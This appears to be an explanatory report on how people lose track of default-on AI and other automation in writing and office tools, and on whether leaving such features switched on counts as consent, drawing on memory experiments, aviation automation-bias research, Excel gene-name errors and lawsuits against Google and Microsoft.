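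Even so, 38% is lower than the score of about half that people would have got if they had forgotten and guessed. Participants instead tended to claim the AI's ideas as their own once they had written them up, much as Perfect and Stark's students claimed ideas they had improved.

In the two mixed cases, participants said an idea was their own about 62% of the time when it had come from the AI and 64% of the time when it was theirs, so asking them who had the idea would have revealed almost nothing. Their answers about sentences were far more informative. They claimed to have written about 79% of the sentences they had written themselves, but only 20% of those they had produced with AI.

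Sentences were easier to attribute because participants saw them again in the test, but not the original keywords. More than half said they used style to decide, including tone, grammar and British or American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants were mostly remembering, since people in other studies were right only 50% to 55% of the time at telling AI text from human text. But recognising one's own writing is probably easier than recognising a stranger's as human, which weakens the comparison.

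### Why using AI for both steps seemed to help

People who used AI for both the idea and the sentence were right about where the idea came from 79.3% of the time. If the two falls in odds had simply combined, they would have been right only 8% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that working in a consistent way helps people remember, and suggest that people who must rely on memory should do a whole task either alone or with AI.

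Participants may have recovered without remembering the ideas any better. They had to work backwards from a sentence to the idea behind it, and someone who recognised a sentence as the chatbot's may have assumed that the idea was too, which is correct only when the AI did both steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who had an idea themselves usually still claimed it after the AI had written the sentence. But answers about the sentence and the idea were so closely linked that a model of both together failed to fit the data.

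They therefore modelled ideas and sentences separately to estimate how often participants remembered a source and how often they guessed. Participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they guessed, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI.

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had written up an idea from the AI themselves, their average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had worked alone. In the mixed cases, they were no more confident about an idea's source when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end of the test, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so a person with 40 correct answers about ideas would typically have estimated about 45.

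### The chatbot was in plain view

The chatbot sat in a visible sidebar, which is the most important limit on applying the results to built-in AI features. Participants had to turn to the sidebar, type a request, read the reply and paste something in. Each of those steps could help them remember later, and a writer who accepts grey inline text takes none of them. Source monitoring theory therefore suggests that inline text would be harder to trace, but Zindulka and colleagues didn't test any, and they say that a different interface could give different results. A short completion such as "forward to seeing you" also contains no real idea whose source a writer could misremember.

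Participants also always knew whether they had the chatbot. A worker who doesn't know that a feature is on can't remember using AI, however good her memory is.

Real documents also pass between writer and AI far more often than these sentences did. The doctor who wrote *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026) typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, and says it becomes hard to tell one's own wording from the AI's when the AI edits between rounds. The article reports no empirical evidence on this. *The AI Memory Gap* comes close to providing some, but each idea in it passed between person and AI at most once.

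### Forgetting and not admitting

A person who doesn't credit the AI may still remember what it contributed. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI drafts, and used the fourth exactly as the AI had written it. They then posted the cards on a blog-style website with a blank author field.

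Most participants felt the AI's postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each of the three methods that used AI, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't feel they own AI text but name themselves as its author. Forgetting can't explain it, because participants filled in the field when they uploaded the text.

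Deliberate concealment doesn't fully explain it either. In a follow-up, 96 people chose authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. Some people in the original study may never have thought to list software in an author field. One participant compared AI to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits. The two studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole increase.

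The follow-up also shows that the habit isn't limited to AI. Participants received another postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though AI wrote that one too. Seventy-nine people credited Sasha, only eight more than credited the AI.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) supports the finding about ownership. AI suggestions made writers feel less ownership of a text, even when they had asked for the suggestions. Basing the suggestions on a sample of the writer's own style restored some of that feeling. Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit from personalisation, but they had few participants. If the newer result holds, tools that imitate users' tone could make them feel more like the author even when they contribute no more to the text.

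Some people also stay quiet about using AI because they are embarrassed. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* that people's willingness to disclose AI use often had little to do with how much they felt the work was theirs. Some feared that a simple "made with AI" label would take away credit for what they had done. One respondent said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails". The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

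In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas looked for the same reluctance by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. The figure for peers was 30 percentage points higher. The researchers suspect that students hid their own use out of shame, but KQED, a public broadcaster, pointed out that the students may also have overestimated their peers' use.

### Declaring AI use from memory

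Any rule that asks authors to declare AI use from memory works only if they remember it and are willing to report it. A form that lists AI as an option, or a workplace where nobody looks down on using it, can make authors more willing, but neither helps someone who believes the AI's idea was her own.

Suppose an honest author remembers as well as the average participant in *The AI Memory Gap*. She would declare about 38 of every 100 ideas that came from the AI but that she wrote up herself. She would also credit the AI with about 36 of every 100 ideas that were her own but that the AI had put into words. A false declaration is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, and an author's confidence does little to show that her declaration is accurate.

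An author can more easily say whether she used a chatbot on a report than which of the report's arguments came from it, and she can answer both questions more accurately that day than months later. But people can get even the first question wrong when AI features are on by default, because someone who doesn't know that her editor contains AI will sincerely say she used none.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure can't depend on memory alone and may need software that logs what the AI contributed. Such a log can correct people's memories, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI image editing, participants judged to what extent each part of a picture was their own work, then looked at a record of how they had made it. One participant remembered making specific choices about some buildings and decided that the buildings were more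 of a joint effort than they had seemed. Another remembered making a specific request about a road but still called the road mainly the AI's work, because they had settled for a result that wasn't what they wanted.

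## Do people check automation they have forgotten about?

People often fail to check automation even when they know it is running and have heard that it makes mistakes. If they have forgotten about it, or never knew about it, they have no reason to look for the errors it makes. Much of the evidence comes from aircraft cockpits, where psychologists studied the problem decades before generative AI reached office software. The best long-term record from an office program is of a default in Microsoft Excel that turns gene names into dates.

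### Losing track of a machine

Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on their current setting, or mode. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, in *Behind Human Error*, describes this as a breakdown between person and machine. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a design in which the mode changes what an action does.

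The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 may have begun when the crew set the descent in the wrong mode. The same dial set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. SA Technologies, a firm led by the engineer Mica Endsley, lists the accident as a possible mode error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. They probably wanted 3.3 degrees, which at landing speeds is less than 1,000 feet a minute.

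Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in and so what it will do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots keep track of their flight computers. In "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" (1993), they argued that more independent automation is harder to track because it can change mode without a command from the pilot. The crew may then learn of the change only when the aircraft does something unexpected, which researchers call an automation surprise. Some Gmail users may have had a mild automation surprise when it went from offering stock replies to offering whole drafts.

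People who only monitor a system also understand less of what is happening. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which did more of the work for some participants than for others. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people being given the answer instead of working it out. A worker who reads only the summary of a thread is in a similar position if a colleague asks her why the team chose one supplier over another.

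### Errors of omission and commission

In this research, complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should, and automation bias means following an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Both experts and beginners can become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one.

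Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*.

Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

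Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct instructions and six wrong ones, and failed to announce the other six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

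The aid nevertheless improved their overall scores. Skitka's averages allow a breakdown of where they gained and lost:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was silent or wrong, a net gain of five. A company that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it wouldn't see that the remaining errors had shifted to the cases where the aid failed.

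The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events that it failed to announce. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did something similar in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them to check for five other signs of fire. The same pilots later said on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Blind faith may not be the whole reason, since, as Aviation Today pointed out, a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

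### A system missing from the manual

Unlike the pilots in these studies, airline pilots flying the Boeing 737 MAX at first didn't know about its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was active by default whenever a pilot flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on one sensor at a time.

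The US House transportation committee's final report, from 2020, describes how Boeing got the regulator to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain countered it more than 20 times while the crew tried to follow a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The committee concluded that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening and respond.

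A different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft a day earlier. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor it was using and landed safely. People can therefore sometimes stop a system they have never heard of, although they can't describe it to anyone else. The captain's written report didn't mention that the crew had switched off the motor, and it left out some of the most important symptoms, so the maintenance staff and the next crew had little information about the fault.

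Knowing about the system didn't prevent the next crash. Boeing had told airlines how to respond to the fault before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Flight data in the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report suggest that the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail surface, couldn't move the surface by hand, and switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

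To work out what has gone wrong in office software, as in a falling aircraft, people need a mental model, meaning a rough idea of what the system does and why. The office worker who thought a formula had filled in her column has the wrong model, because AI filled it in. If she finds a complaint about a rude driver labelled "billing", she will look for a mistake in the formula, find no formula, and correct that one cell without suspecting the others.

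The specific figures from the cockpit studies probably don't apply to office work. Pilots have to act within seconds and a mistake can kill people, whereas an office worker can usually take ten minutes to check a column and lose only that time. But pilots also train for failures and have independent instruments to check against. Office workers rarely have either, and they get no physical warning when a cell is wrong.

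### Genes that turned into dates

Geneticists give genes short names, which until recently included SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone types or pastes those names into Excel, its default settings change them to 2-Sep and 1-Mar without displaying a message. Researchers first described the problem in 2004.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the supplementary files of papers that 18 journals published between 2005 and 2015. They found 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, and in 704 of them (19.6%) Excel had turned some gene names into dates or numbers. In several files the errors were in the first few lines, so the papers' authors and reviewers probably hadn't checked the lists closely. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so a reader couldn't work out the original names.

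Those findings got a lot of attention, and Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected to find fewer errors afterwards. They scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 (30.9%) of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists. The yearly rate ranged from 28.1% to 32.9% and showed no clear fall after 2016.

The overall figure was higher than in 2016 partly because Abeysooriya and colleagues' software also detected gene names that had been turned into dates and then into numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. If it converts SEPT2 to 2 September 2016 and someone then reformats the cell as text, perhaps to recover the name, the cell shows 42615. In a sample of affected files, about 16% had errors of this kind. Excluding that share of affected files would lower the overall figure from 30.9% to about 26%, so the wider range of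 journals probably explains the rest of the difference.

When the conversion happens, people probably miss it more than 30.9% of the time, because many of the other lists will have contained no names that the software would convert. But we can't tell from the files what their authors knew. Some may never have heard of the problem, while others may have read about it in 2016 and forgotten by the time they pasted in their next list.

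In 2020 the committee that names human genes changed the names of genes that Excel was auto-correcting. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, for example, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. According to the committee's account in *Genenames.org*, it had become clear that advising people to change their Excel settings wouldn't solve the problem. *The importance of being the HGNC* puts the number of renamed genes at 27 and explains that people working with tens of thousands of genes often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring".

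The old gene names remain in old data and in other species, so the errors didn't stop at once. *Gene Updater* describes a check of journal files from June 2022, in which 28 of the 81 files with gene names contained date errors. The sample is small and consists of files rather than papers, so it can't show whether the renaming had begun to help.

Microsoft took longer still to release an option to turn off some automatic conversions. It began testing one in 2022, but Microsoft's *Control data conversions in Excel* listed support for dates as planned. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates the general release to 19 October 2023, 19 years after the first published description of the problem. By then the option covered dates, but according to Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, it didn't work while a macro (a stored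 series of commands) was running.

Excel still converts text such as "JAN1" to dates by default. With the option off, it leaves "JAN1" alone but may still convert "JAN-1", according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*. Like Gmail's settings, the option helps only people who know about the conversion.

Knowledge of a default can also go out of date. Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets did not convert gene names typed or pasted into it, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, had no way to turn conversion off permanently. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues found that Google Sheets converted the names and LibreOffice didn't. A geneticist who switched to Google Sheets in 2016 to avoid the problem could have had it again by then without changing anything.

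Excel uses a fixed rule, not AI, to decide which strings of letters and digits look like dates, so it makes the same mistake every time. These errors are still the best long record of an unnoticed default, because they are easy to recognise in public files years later. No gene is officially named 2-Sep, so a program can search for that error. A program has nothing to search for when an AI summary leaves out an objection or an AI proofreader deletes "may have" from a report.

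The Excel error's regularity also makes it much easier to catch than an AI error. Ziemann and colleagues suggest copying the gene names into a new sheet and sorting them, which brings the converted names to the top. The check takes seconds, but only someone who knows about the conversion would think of it. Sorting would not show which of four hundred plausible categories a language model got wrong.

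### Doctors who knew about the AI

In several large American health systems, the software that holds patients' records uses AI to draft replies to their messages. Clinicians know that AI wrote the drafts, and can edit them, send them as they are or write their own replies.

In a simulation published in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages using AI drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

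Doctors in real clinics seem warier. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every message by default. They used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another live trial in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In a third trial, access to drafts made doctors spend longer reading and didn't reduce the time they spent replying. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance.

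The two sets of results are compatible. Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors read the drafts they do use, and an edited draft can still contain the original error. The simulation tested doctors' checking directly, but no real patient was waiting, so some may have read less carefully than usual. The researchers also chose the share of faulty drafts. For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite an earlier test with invented cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unedited. Newer models may make fewer errors, but people tend to check less as a system improves, so doctors may not catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

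Radiologists showed a stronger version of the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

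People do better when the evidence against the AI is plain to see. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 students to decide whether simulated tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. Half of the students saw a label above each sample giving an AI's answer. On the ten samples where the label was wrong, these students made 2.21 errors on average, about three times the 0.69 made by students without the AI, but they still got nearly eight in ten right. Scores varied so widely that a minority who usually followed the label probably made many of the mistakes.

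People who know about automation can check for the kinds of mistake it tends to make, but they may not do so. Without that knowledge, they can find such mistakes only by chance, perhaps during ordinary proofreading, as the first Lion Air crew happened on the right switches. Even specialist knowledge may go unused. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software developers about security and then watched them write code with an AI assistant. None asked for secure code in their first instruction, including those who had explained the relevant risks a few minutes earlier. They left security to be checked afterwards, if they had time.

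### Checking a summary

Summaries are harder to check than drafts or tissue samples because the evidence is in a separate record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. According to one AI summary, a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In the full record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the first dose well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The rater caught the false reason by checking the record. The summary read well, so a doctor who relied on it to save time would have had no reason to do the same.

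The raters in that study were looking for faults, so it shows how a summary can mislead but not how often a busy reader would notice. Evidence from clinical notes suggests that deliberate review catches many errors. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of software that turns consultations into notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A doctor can compare the note with her own memory of the consultation, but the office worker who was away while her colleagues discussed the contract has no memory of the discussion to check the summary against.

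## Does leaving a feature switched on count as consent?

Leaving a feature on can count as consent if the user knows that the company is asking and will treat silence as a yes. Few users of default-on AI know this. Courts and regulators have started to address the problem for AI features that read people's email or raise their bills, but have barely addressed it for features that change what people write.

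### What consent requires

The standard account of consent comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe consent as authorising someone else to do something. For consent to be valid, a competent person must receive the relevant facts (disclosure), understand them (understanding), decide without coercion or manipulation (voluntariness), and do something that signals agreement.

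The first three conditions can be met even if the user never changes the setting. A vendor can disclose a feature on a help page, and a user can read the page, understand it and freely leave the feature on. The main problem is that inaction doesn't show the vendor whether a user has consented, because the setting looks the same when a user has never heard of the feature.

Silence can sometimes express consent, though. In a 1976 essay on tacit consent, the philosopher A. John Simmons imagined a company chairman who tells his board that he is moving the next meeting to another day and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only when people know that consent is called for, have a definite period in which to object and know when it ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not leave them much worse off.

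A Gmail user who got thread summaries in a general rollout may well know none of this. Turning them off takes several steps and may also turn off the proofreader, which is annoying but not a severe penalty. The default therefore falls short as consent more because she may lack this knowledge than because opting out is difficult. Google used a pop-up to ask some users in Europe and Japan to choose, which came much closer to the chairman's question.

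An employee's consent may also not be fully voluntary. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2020 that employers usually can't rely on their staff's consent, because people may fear the consequences of refusing. An office worker whose manager expects her to have read the AI summary before a meeting isn't entirely free to turn summaries off.

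### Three things to agree to

A user who leaves an AI feature on might be agreeing to any of three things, and each calls for different information.

| What she might agree to | What she would need to know | Law that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of her data | What the AI reads and what the company does with it | Privacy and wiretapping law |
| Paying for the feature | The price, and whether she can have the software without AI | Consumer law |
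| Having her work shaped | How the tool tends to change wording, emphasis or opinions | Very little |

Agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others. The office worker may be happy for Google to process her email to sort out the promotions, but may never have considered that a summary would determine what she knows about a contract.

### *Thele v. Google*

In the main American case on data, Thomas Thele sued Google over the Gmail setting in a federal court in California in November 2025. Thele alleges that Google used to offer Gemini's smart features as an opt-in, then switched them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025, according to the summary of his complaint in National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025). The text beside the setting still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". Thele says he never turned it on. If he is right, the setting showed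 him as having agreed when he had not.

Google denies wrongdoing and has denied using Gmail content to train Gemini. When similar accusations spread on social media that November, a spokesperson told The Verge that Google hadn't changed anyone's settings.

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 without deciding whether leaving a setting untouched amounts to consent. US federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have "standing", which requires a concrete injury, and Wise found that Thele and a second plaintiff hadn't shown one. They had listed the kinds of financial, medical and other information that Gemini could have accessed, but hadn't identified any that it did access. "Plaintiffs have not observed their data being used by Gemini," she wrote, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave targeted advertisements and personalised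 suggestions as examples of what they might have observed.

This requirement is hardest to meet for the features people are least likely to notice. A summary at the top of a thread would at least show that Gemini had processed that thread, although a court might still find no harm. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies against such claims, concludes more generally that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not only what it could do.

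Other federal judges have been more receptive at the same early stage. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes an Illinois case in which a caller alleged that AI had actually transcribed calls to dental clinics without callers' knowledge. The Gmail plaintiffs had no equivalent allegation. The Illinois judge accepted secret listening as an injury in itself but then dismissed the wiretapping claim. In a case about data collection by Google's Chrome browser, a judge let several claims proceed partly because Google hadn't yet shown that users consented, as Mealey's reported in *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026).

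Wise also refused to consider ordering Google to change the feature. She reasoned that the plaintiffs faced no real threat of future harm because they could turn the feature off.

That is true of Thele, who must know about the setting because he sued over it, but not of a user who has never heard of it and so is unlikely to sue. If every court followed this reasoning, the only people able to ask for a change to the default would be those who already knew about the setting and no longer needed the change. Many others could still need it, judging by how many people in Allcott and colleagues' search engine experiment never paid attention to their default.

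A federal appeals court whose rulings bind Wise's court dealt with a similar problem in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018). A shopper said that wipes labelled "flushable" weren't. She could have avoided future harm by not buying them, but the court let her seek an order against the label because she still wanted flushable wipes and couldn't tell whether to believe the label next time. Google could reply that a Gmail user can simply check her settings, but that is a good reply only for users who know where to look.

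Turning off one's own setting also doesn't change other people's. A supplier who has disabled every AI feature in his email may still write to someone whose Gmail summarises his message. The California law that Thele relies on requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, so one person leaving a feature on can't count as consent for the others. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit that makes this argument about Granola, an AI notetaker that captures meetings from a user's computer without appearing as a participant. Granola can notify the others, but allegedly only if its customer turns the notices on.

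Wise gave the Gmail plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. In August, MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported a new version that again accuses Google of turning the feature on while presenting it as opt-in. The case was still pending on 22 October, when Bleicher and Landis published their account.

### A pre-ticked box in Germany

European judges have answered the question that Wise didn't reach. In 2013 a German company called Planet49 ran an online prize draw whose entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting tracking cookies. A federation of consumer groups sued. On 1 October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent. A user might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box, so the company couldn't tell whether an untouched tick meant consent.

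The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

But a company in the EU doesn't always need consent to process personal data. The GDPR gives six legal grounds for doing so, including the need to perform a contract and the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the user's rights don't outweigh those interests. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users who hadn't objected. Meta relied on legitimate interests, so its opt-out could be lawful without treating users' silence as consent.

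Private email is harder to process on that basis. A separate EU directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and generally requires the consent of the users concerned before anyone else intercepts or stores their messages. This may be one reason Google asks for consent in Europe.

### Paying for Copilot

In the payment cases, the companies gave their customers some notice. On 27 October 2025 the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 home subscriptions. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. Microsoft announced this in a blog post and two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically.

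The regulator alleges that these messages misled about 2.7 million people into thinking they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A third option, the "Classic" plan, kept the old features at the old price without Copilot. Subscribers saw it only after they had selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. If all 2.7 million had renewed at the annual prices without finding it, they would together have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more in a year.

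In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung distinguish three alleged falsehoods: that subscribers had to accept the AI, that they had to pay more, and that they had only two choices. The first is about having AI in the software at all, whatever it costs.

By Simmons' conditions, Microsoft's subscribers were better placed to consent by silence than Gmail's users, because they had a notice, a renewal date and a way to refuse. But if the regulator is right, Microsoft misled them about their alternatives, as if the chairman in Simmons' example had told the board that it could either meet on the new day or resign. In that case, their silence shows only that they preferred paying more to losing Word.

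Ten days after the regulator sued, Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds. Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* quotes the company's admission that "we could have been clearer". To get the money back, subscribers had to switch to a cheaper plan before the end of 2025. The remedy therefore had a default too, since those who did nothing kept Copilot and went on paying for it.

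Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a July analysis by the law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned the Classic plan. It describes the plan as a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, with a frozen version of the software that was due to be discontinued. It also argues that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model".

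The last argument implies that people who subscribe to software that changes consent to the changes in advance. This is plausible for a redesigned toolbar, but less so for a change as large as a 45% price rise for a new kind of product. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have difficulty, because the argument explains why it added Copilot but not why it left out the cheaper plan. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote.

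The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) reports that Microsoft added Copilot partway through people's subscriptions at no charge, then moved them to a more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. The Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without. Customers had therefore got used to the feature before they had to decide whether it was worth an extra £25 a year. The regulator's case page, CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), lists no findings so far and schedules evidence gathering until December and an update by the end of the year. The CMA is relying on existing consumer law, since new British rules on subscription contracts are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch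 consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

Both regulators are looking only at home subscriptions. An office worker doesn't pay for her own copy of Word, so these cases wouldn't help her even if Microsoft lost.

### Agreeing to be influenced

The privacy and payment cases would not help someone whose proofreading tool had deleted "may have" from her report. Even if Google processed her data lawfully and her employer paid a fair and well-advertised price, she could still be unaware that the tool tends to make her sound more certain.

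People can consent to an influence they don't notice, as patients do when they agree to an anaesthetic. Consent depends on whether the person understood beforehand what would happen and could have refused. By that standard, the failure of warnings in the Cornell experiments is a bigger problem for self-protection than for consent. A writer who knows about a tool's slant and chooses to use it anyway has agreed to the risk, even if knowing about it doesn't protect her.

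Vendors rarely give users enough information for leaving a feature on to count as consent. Users can't tell from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" which way a tool tends to skew their work. A company could run a test like Tsirtsis and colleagues' on its own proofreader and publish the result in a sentence, such as "this tool often removes words that express doubt".

The law requires almost nothing of the kind. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which an over-confident sales report probably wouldn't. Its labelling duties cover whether AI produced something, but barely address how the AI changed the writer's meaning.

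Parents and students sued Google in Texas on 1 December 2026 to make it disable the AI features in its education products, which over 150 million students use worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*). They allege harm to children's privacy, education and "self-actualization". Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from lawyers on the parents' side, refers to children's "mental autonomy" and accuses Google of telling schools that they will lose Google Search for students if they disable its AI for those students. If so, the schools' agreement wouldn't be very voluntary either. These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun, and the parents may struggle to prove that a particular feature changed how a particular child thinks.

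### The case for leaving features on

The best argument for default-on features is that asking about everything doesn't produce real consent, because people who face constant requests learn to click them away. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed this in *Trained to accept?* (2010), a field experiment with more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a consent request looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it. If even people who had installed a privacy tool clicked out of habit, many Gmail users would probably accept a pop-up for each AI feature without thinking about it.

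Defenders can add that many people benefit from features they would never have looked for. Hardly anyone consented to a spam filter, but few would want Google to turn it off until they did. On this view, a good default that objectors can easily turn off respects users more than a string of questions they don't want to answer.

This is a good argument for having defaults, but it doesn't show that people who leave a feature on have consented to it. A company that relies on the argument is claiming that it chose well for its users, and it should have to show that they are better off. The argument is weaker when opting out means losing other tools, or when users can find the alternative only by starting to cancel their subscription.

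A company might try to close the gap by announcing the default openly, and several experiments have tested whether such disclosure weakens a default's effect. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want near the end of life, with some answers already selected. Telling people about the preselected answers, either beforehand or afterwards with a chance to revise the form, didn't remove their effect. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with real money, in which a default donation raised the amount participants gave to cut carbon emissions. Explaining the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. Yavor Paunov and colleagues (2019) even found that disclosure made a default more effective, perhaps because people trusted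 whoever had been open with them.

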